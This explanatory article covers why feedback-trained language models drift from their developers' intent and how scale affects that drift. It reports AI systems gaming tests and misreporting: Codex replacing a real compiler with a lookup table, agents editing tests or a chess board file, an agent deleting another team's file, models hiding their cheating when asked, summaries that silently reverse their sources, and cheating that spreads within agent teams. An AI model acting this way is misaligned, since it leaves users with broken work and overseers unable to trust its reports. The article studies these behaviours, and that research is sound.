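# Why larger language models trained on feedback still deviate from what their developers intend

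## What is the gap between trained and intended behaviour, and what does scaling change?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. They then train this model on feedback, meaning judgements of its outputs by people, other models or automatic tests. Training on feedback turned text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT, but it has never made them behave exactly as their developers want. The gap is the difference between how a trained model behaves and how its developers intended it to behave. Scaling means increasing model size, training data or computing power.

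*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave an early comparison of the effects of feedback training and model size. The researchers started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They trained each version on the judgements of about 40 contractors and called the results InstructGPT. Raters then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had not used in training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt written to help it follow instructions. Contractors who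 had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

Training on feedback also took much less computation than pretraining. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second.

This experiment compares a small model trained with feedback to a large one trained without it, so it measures the effect of feedback but gives little evidence about the effect of size once both models have had feedback. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3, while the small one, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The headline figure counts the preferences of raters who had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customers wanted.

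### From text prediction to reward

InstructGPT's recipe became the standard one, and most later methods change one or two of its steps.

Pretraining, the first step, produces a base model that continues whatever text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the name, then continues with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia, as a scraped web page might. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate good answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote demonstrations, and the dataset contained about 13,000 prompts.

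Writing good answers is slow, and choosing between answers is quicker. So in the third step raters compare outputs. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The fourth step uses the pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Training it requires a rule that connects numbers to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

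$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-d)}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $P$ is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. $P$ depends only on $d$, the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for the first answer gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula gives every answer one underlying strength and treats disagreement between raters as noise. A mistake that most raters share becomes part of the score instead of averaging out as noise would.

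The fifth step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy because the method treats it as a rule for choosing outputs, answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT). The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure, from comparisons onwards, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective in its common form:

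$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and the policy's answers. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

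This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because, for any one prompt, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

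Suppose that a coding model, before reinforcement learning, writes a sound solution 20% of the time, a shortcut that merely passes the tests 1% of the time, and failing code the rest of the time. The reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The formula multiplies the probability of each kind of passing answer by $\exp(5)$, about 148. After division by $Z$, sound solutions make up 93% of answers, shortcuts nearly 5% and failures about 2.5%. The model now writes sound solutions far more often, but it also takes the shortcut more than four times as often. Both kinds of passing answer get the same reward, so their ratio stays at twenty to one. If the shortcut scored 0.1 higher than the sound solution and $\beta$ were 0.02, its odds against the sound solution would grow 148-fold and it would dominate. This is a simple case of overoptimisation, in which a higher score no longer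 brings better results.

The formula gives the end point of ideal training, but real training stops short of it. Many large runs also drop the penalty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out and cites other large-scale training reports that do the same. The starting model still matters in such runs, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers that the policy produces.

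Rafailov and colleagues also showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Solving the last equation for $r$ gives the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, and $Z$ cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. The policy can then learn directly from the comparisons, though it still encodes a learned reward.

### AI feedback and verifiable rewards

Human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect, so developers often have a language model make them instead. The mathematics stays the same, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy then learns from one model's approximation of human judgement, including that model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

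Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program wherever a program can check the answer. In mathematics, the program compares the final number with a known one. For code, it usually runs unit tests, which call the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected outputs. Lambert gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number. The tests check that it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. Some developers give partial credit for each test passed.

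The balance between RLHF and RLVR has shifted considerably since 2022, when RLHF was the last and central stage of training. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from late 2024 whose creators coined the name RLVR, used about a million preference pairs and then only some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reversed the emphasis with its reasoning model R1, running RLVR on reasoning problems until the results levelled off and mixing in reward models trained on preferences only near the end. Reinforcement learning for R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. That share has since grown. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between two successive OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3. In several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers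 train a set of specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then train one final model to match them all. Developers still use RLHF in these pipelines, mostly for style, tone and other qualities that no program can check. This history rests largely on open models because the leading closed developers publish little about how much they use each method.

### Three parts of the gap

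Wang and colleagues write $r^*$ for what developers really want and $\tilde r$ for the proxy reward, the score that training raises in its place, and they define the proxy gap as $r^* - \tilde r$. For the purpose of asking what scale can fix, it helps to put the feedback, $f$, in between:

$$r^* - \tilde r = (r^* - f) + (f - \tilde r)$$

The first bracket is the difference between the intention and the feedback, and the second is the difference between the feedback and the learned reward. The subtraction is only notation, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. In practice, the proxy needs to put answers in the same order as the intention does. A policy can also earn full reward in training and still behave differently in situations that training did not cover, and the equation does not include this part of the gap.

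A coding assistant graded by unit tests can show all of them. Its developers want functions that are correct for every input, reasonably fast, and easy to maintain.

Feedback can reward behaviour that developers did not intend. A function that contains only a table of the three expected outputs passes all three of Lambert's Fibonacci tests. So does the book's sample solution, a textbook recursion that would need about 40 billion function calls to reach the fiftieth number. Neither is what the developers had in mind, yet both receive a reward of 1. Human feedback has the same problem. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, which Ouyang and colleagues justified with the words "since this is what we really care about". The finished model also hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected the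 cause was their own instruction to raters to reward humility about what one knows. Sycophancy, agreement with users at the expense of accuracy, can arise in the same way.

The gap between feedback and the learned reward almost disappears when test results feed directly into training, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert writes that most RLVR set-ups need no learned reward model because models are robust to overoptimisation in these domains, whereas Wang and colleagues warn that verifiable signals are narrow and leave room for shortcuts. It helps to reconcile these views that an exact checker removes the errors of a learned reward but doesn't fix a test suite that checks too little.

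Now suppose that the developers also want readable code, and train a reward model on programmers' comparisons. The programmers choose clear code every time, but clear code in the data often has many comments, and the reward model learns to reward comments instead. This error arises in learning from the feedback, which was correct. InstructGPT gives a rough measure of this kind of error. Its reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of unfamiliar raters 70%. Two raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward models did nearly as well as another person would have. These are averages over ordinary answers, though, and may not hold for the unusual, highest-scoring answers that reinforcement learning moves the policy towards.

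**Reward in training versus behaviour in new situations.** *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an imagined agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red, so reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to either. For the coding assistant, making the tests pass corresponds to reaching red things. If the test files were always locked during training, correcting the code and making the tests pass earned the same reward. In a company's repository where the assistant can edit the tests, it can make them pass without correcting the code, and Wang and colleagues list test rewriting among the known exploits of coding agents. If the files had been editable during training and edited tests had earned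 reward, the same behaviour would belong under the first heading.

Hubinger and colleagues called the match between the reward and the programmers' intention "outer alignment". They used "inner alignment" for the problem of a model that itself searches for outputs that do well on an internal objective, when that objective differs from the reward. The third part used here is broader, because behaviour can also fail to carry over to new situations in models that do no such search.

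These cases can look alike to users. Someone who finds a hard-coded answer in a program cannot tell whether there were too few tests, a reward model misjudged the code, or the assistant applied a habit that is harmless elsewhere in a setting where it does harm. The remedy depends on the cause, and so does how much scaling can help.

### Five things that can grow

Claims about scale often leave open what is being scaled. At least five quantities can grow, more or less independently.

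| What grows | Where it could narrow the gap | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Behaviour in new situations | Errors in the feedback |
| Reward model | Feedback versus learned reward | Errors in the feedback |
| Amount of feedback | Feedback versus learned reward; new situations, if the feedback covers them | Errors that raters or tests repeat |
| Reinforcement learning compute | Tasks on which reward and intention agree | Any disagreement between the two |
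| Reasoning at the time of use | Behaviour in new situations | Whatever training has rewarded |

A larger base model starts every later stage of training with more knowledge. It may learn what the developers intend from only a few examples, but it may also find the shortcut sooner. It can affect the first part of the gap only indirectly, for instance when developers use the stronger model as a judge or to write better tests.

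Reward models don't have to grow with policies. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, including the 175-billion-parameter one, partly to save compute and partly because training the largest reward models could be unstable. A larger reward model should predict raters' judgments more accurately, including their mistaken ones.

The kind of feedback can matter more than the amount. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, although its datasets held only tens of thousands of prompts. The public tasks leaned towards classification and short questions that a program can mark, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, and more examples of the same kind would not have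 fixed that mismatch.

Reinforcement learning compute has the most exact scaling law of the feedback stages. In more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the compute spent, $R_C$ is the average reward on held-out problems, $R_0$ is the reward at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which half the total gain has arrived, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. Early measurements predicted the later course of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely. The ceiling depended on the method: computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. It depended on the base model too. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which covers the same experiments, a larger model matched and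 then passed an 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a caution. It finds extrapolation to twice the compute highly reliable in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning.

These curves show how fully a policy learns to earn the proxy reward from its checker, because Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on problems drawn from the same collection as the training set. A coding assistant that reached a ceiling of 1 on the three Fibonacci tests might still have done so with the lookup table.

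When a model reasons at the time of use, it writes out more intermediate steps or tries several answers before it replies, without changing its parameters. This can help it notice that a test is incomplete or that a request rests on a false premise, though a model that has learned to satisfy the tests could use the extra reasoning for that. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference* treats the compute used for this reasoning and the compute used for reinforcement learning as separate trends, but in practice they tend to rise together. Lambert notes that heavy reinforcement learning often leads models to write longer answers, and that the extra length is associated with better results.

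Comparisons between commercial models rarely isolate one kind of scaling. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came only from later training. If so, a larger base model cannot explain any change in honesty or test-gaming between those releases, even though the newer models were more capable.

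## Do larger and newer models deviate less?

On a fixed set of programming tasks, stronger models usually deviate less from what their developers intend than weaker ones. The improvement is uneven from one release to the next, and even the strongest models exploit flawed tests. But larger models do worse than smaller ones at summarising documents that contradict what they have learned.

Some studies compare large and small models from the same family. These models share most of their training data and methods, so size explains much of any difference between them, although developers may tune each size separately. Other studies compare a developer's successive releases. The base model, the feedback and the amount of reinforcement learning can all change at once between releases, so these studies can show that deviations have become rarer without showing why. Controlled training runs at several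 sizes isolate the effect of size better than any comparison of released models.

### Size within one family

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether a model reports what a document claims even when the claim contradicts its training. They built 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each. Both documents in a pair use the same template and present their claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One claim agrees with what models have learned, and the other conflicts with it. Each model summarised both documents, and a second language model judged whether the summaries reported the claims unaltered. A summary with a clearly separate disclaimer still counted as faithful. The measure, called FaithGap, is

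$$\text{FaithGap} = P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{confirming document}) - P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{opposing document})$$

A FaithGap of zero means a model's disagreement with the source does not affect its summary. In Meta's open Llama 3.1 models, FaithGap rose from 7.2 percentage points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion. The 70-billion-parameter model reported 69.6% of the opposing claims faithfully. FaithGap also rose with size in two other open families after preference training, but in one of them, it had not risen with size before that training.

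| Models | FaithGap, smaller model | FaithGap, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, finished (8B, 70B) | 7.2 | 26.1 |
| OLMo-3, after preference training (7B, 32B) | 11.3 | 24.7 |
| Tülu 3, finished (8B, 70B) | 23.2 | 31.4 |
| Tülu 3, after preference training (8B, 70B) | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| Tülu 3, before preference training (8B, 70B) | 6.3 | 4.2 |

Preference training here means direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues. The larger Tülu 3 model had a slightly smaller FaithGap than the small model before this stage and a larger one afterwards, so size increased FaithGap only in combination with this training. Tülu 3 also starts from the same base models as Llama 3.1. The two finished 8-billion-parameter models therefore differ only in their later training, and that difference moved FaithGap from 7.2 to 23.2, almost as much as going from 8 to 70 billion parameters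 did within Llama 3.1. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that a larger model holds firmer beliefs and detects conflicts more reliably, which would give preference training more to amplify.

Some of these overrides may be intended. Developers train models not to spread health misinformation or social prejudice, and a model that declines to summarise a document containing either may be doing what its developer wanted. When models summarised without first writing out their reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest FaithGap, 32.3 points, but it typically failed openly. On opposing documents about safety-related subjects, it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. Tülu 3 70B had a similar FaithGap after preference training, but it silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of such cases, up from 6.2% before that stage. A developer would probably not want a summary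 that tells readers the opposite of what the source claims, especially when a disclaimer would have served the same safety aim.

Safety training doesn't explain all of the FaithGap either. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the training without the safety data, supervised fine-tuning still produced a gap of 8.7 points, and preference training added another 11.5. Perhaps whoever compared the answers preferred true statements to false ones, and the models learned to apply that preference even when the task was to report somebody else's claim. FaithGap adds refusals and reversals together, so its rise in Llama 3.1 shows that the larger model overrides its sources more often, but not all of those overrides are necessarily departures from what Meta intended. Early tests also found that sycophancy increased with model size.

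Model size had little effect on cheating at games in one study. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text versions of games such as Wordle, with a simulated file system in which the researchers had planted ways to cheat. A hidden file might hold the solution, or the game's source code might contain an exploitable bug. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Because the researchers knew where every exploit was, a program could record each use without anyone having to interpret the model's behaviour.

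Averaged over the four kinds of exploit, GPT-5.4 cheated in 8.5% of runs and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 10.0%. The whole difference comes from the planted bugs, which GPT-5.4 exploited in 7 of 25 runs (28%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 10 of 25 (40%). With only five runs in each of five games, that test is too small to establish an effect.

### Stronger models on long programming tasks

The best evidence that more capable models deviate less comes from software development. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, which are models that write, run and revise code in a loop, to build 30 programs from scratch. The smallest was a parser for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' own version, and the largest was an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

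The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. When it has finished, the researchers run hidden tests that combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter results, while a hidden test may ask for all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification passes both sets. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

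$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the reward hacking gap. They ran about 2,000 trials with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several models from Chinese developers. Strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, and their results differed only on the hidden ones. $\Delta$ shrank as models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, went up, but it did not reach zero for any of them. Claude Code, the agent that ran Opus 4.6, had a $\Delta$ of roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three methods for searching among candidate programs.

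These models come from different developers, so the trend with MMLU mixes the effects of size, data and later training. Zhao and colleagues also inspected a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns that a join had created. A programmer with limited skill who wasn't trying to exploit the tests might well have made the same mistake. The smaller $\Delta$ of stronger models therefore shows mainly that they build better software. It is weaker evidence that they are less likely to exploit a test when they find a way to. In either case, a smaller $\Delta$ is better for a developer who wants a working database.

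The clearest exploit came from a capable agent, Codex, which was asked to write a compiler for the C programming language. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" just looked up each input in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search method kept the candidate that scored highest on the visible tests, so it kept the table instead of the real compiler.

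Using more computing power for search did not reliably reduce $\Delta$. Typical values stayed above zero, and the worst cases often became worse as the search went on. Better tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, $\Delta$ fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that is able to build the combined features but lacks the signal to do so, and can backfire when those features are hard to build at all. Greater capability can therefore help under some conditions, since a stronger model can make use of better tests that a weaker one would fail.

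### Successive releases

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark that first appeared in November 2025, looks more directly at deliberate test-gaming. It contains 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with some of its test cases and the script that runs them. An agent can read and edit everything in the folder, so it can copy the expected answers into its program or alter the tests. The researchers count both as reward hacking. To compare releases, they ran ten models in the same simple agent software, from an October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

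They found no significant trend over time across all the models, but with ten models and mostly low rates, they could have missed a moderate trend in either direction. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell with later releases and with greater ability to solve the problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an unusually high rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0%. Anthropic's own tests also showed a decline. Gabor and colleagues report that the company's classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts at tasks prone to reward hacking, and 1% of Sonnet 4.5's.

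Whether a problem's tests were sound affected these rates more than the choice of model did. Nine of the problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. GPT-5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, hard-coded answers on four of those nine, but on only one of the 145 sound problems. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. The rates also depend on how reward hacking is defined. A judging model flagged 4.5% of Sonnet 4's runs as strict reward hacking, but 25.3% once it included heuristic solutions, such as programs that handle small inputs properly and return a fixed guess for large ones.

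Some newer OpenAI models have deviated less than their predecessors, and others have deviated more. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems. It told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program too strong for them to beat. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted to hack the game in 36% of runs. Its successor o3 hacked it in 88%, for example by editing the file that stored the board.

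In the games that Roth and colleagues built, o3 cheated in 16.0% of runs, the later GPT-5-Codex in 23.3%, and the still newer GPT-5.4 in 8.5%. If o3 and GPT-5-Codex share a base model, as SemiAnalysis reports, the increase from o3 to GPT-5-Codex suggests an effect of training after the base model. Reinforcement learning can change such rates. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman on which the rate of exploits rose from 0.6% to 13.9% after reinforcement learning.

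Anthropic's most recent models continue the company's improvement. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, in about 30%. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results very tentative, but if newer models recognise tests more often, some of the measured decline may not carry over to ordinary work.

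### Differences between developers

The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

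| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, a gap that sampling error can't plausibly explain. Small differences in the table mean little, because each scenario ran only a few times and the 95%-style ranges are wide. The range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie here, though they differed by a factor of three on peralice's benchmark.

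Model size does not appear to explain the differences in cheating rates, though outsiders can't check this directly because developers rarely publish the sizes of their commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, a model of the same generation. If scale were the main cause of cheating, or the main cure, models of similar ability should cheat at similar rates. Roth and colleagues' data allow a closer check of this, because they also recorded how often each model won without cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest honest win rate of the 12 models, at 58.3%, and the small open model Gemma 4 31B had the lowest, at 39.6%, but they cheated at almost the same rate (9.5% and 9.0%). GLM-5.1 played nearly as well as Sonnet 4.6 and cheated in 25.9% of runs.

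Most of the spread therefore probably comes from something that differs between developers and between releases, and the obvious candidate is the training done after the base model. Scale may still contribute. OpenAI and Anthropic also make some of the most capable models, so good training practice and high capability tend to occur together, and a ranking of finished products cannot separate their effects. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash may have come last because it belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line, or because it is older than the Gemini 4 models that did better.

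### Harder tasks raise the observed rate

All of these benchmarks test different models on the same tasks. Outside benchmarks, people give better models harder work, and models cheat more on harder work.

Roth and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by setting three games at five levels. They allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Five models played ten games at each level of each game. For most models and games, cheating rose with every step in difficulty. In SpecBench, $\Delta$ similarly rose with program length. For every tenfold increase in length, the 90th percentile of $\Delta$ rose by about 27 points. The worst $\Delta$ was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, since some short programs have parts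 that are difficult to combine and some long ones divide up neatly.

An example with invented numbers shows how a model can improve at every kind of task while its overall record gets worse. Suppose that an old model cheats on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and a new model on 1% and 12%. If a fraction $h$ of the work is hard, the overall rate is

$$\text{rate} = (1-h)\times \text{easy rate} + h \times \text{hard rate}$$

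| | 10% of tasks are hard | 60% of tasks are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| New model | 2.1% | 7.6% |

Hard tasks made up 10% of the old model's work, and it cheated on 3.8% of all its tasks. Users trust the new model with more, so 60% of its tasks are hard, and it cheats on 7.6% of all its tasks. The overall rate has doubled even though the new model cheats less on both easy and hard tasks. With these numbers, the new model's overall rate passes the old model's once hard tasks make up about a quarter of its work.

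A fixed benchmark measures improvement only on tasks about as hard as the ones it contains. Gabor and colleagues note that the decline in reward hacking they found among Anthropic's models might mean that it has moved to harder tasks than the contest problems they used. Likewise, a growing number of incidents does not show that models have become more inclined to cheat, unless somebody has accounted for the harder work they now do.

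Difficulty is one of several circumstances that change the rate for the same model. In Roth and colleagues' games, instructions that explicitly forbade hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it, and a model that had cheated once in a series of games was much more likely to cheat again. Other agents can have a still larger effect, so a low rate for one agent working alone is little evidence of how a team will behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty.

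It is also uncertain how far these rates apply outside the laboratory. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and judged that none had high external validity, the extent to which results carry over to real use. They rated the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible", their term for positive findings with significant limitations.

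Later tests leave little doubt that the behaviour persists in leading models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five of them on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its most capable models at the time, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

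## Are the remaining failures systematic or random?

Both systematic and random failures remain, and the mix depends on the task. When models reason at length or take many actions, their errors differ more from one attempt to the next. On short factual questions, larger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors are the same every time.

The distinction matters because repetition can remove random errors but not systematic ones. In majority voting, a model answers a question several times and its most common answer is used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this can work even for a model that is right only 30% of the time, as long as its wrong answers are spread across many different answers. PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, improved from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems when voting was used with 40 attempts per question.

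Voting, which means sampling many answers and taking the most common, lowers accuracy on questions where a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model answers correctly 30% of the time but gives one wrong answer more often, a vote over many samples will almost never be right. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Compared with a single attempt, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions.

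### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured how much of models' error is random. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far individual answers stray from that average. Statisticians usually average over many retrained copies of a model, but Hägele and colleagues averaged over repeated attempts by one trained model. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance, so it is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if none of the error is bias.

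For a multiple-choice question, one version of the decomposition is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2 = \|y-\bar f\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2$$

where $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, $f$ is the model's answer in the same form, and $\bar f$ is its average over attempts. The study's main results use a similar formula based on KL divergence, and the two versions gave similar patterns.

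Suppose that three systems answer a question whose correct answer is A.

| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% | B (wrong) |
| A 40%, B 60% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% | B (wrong) |
| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% | A (right) |

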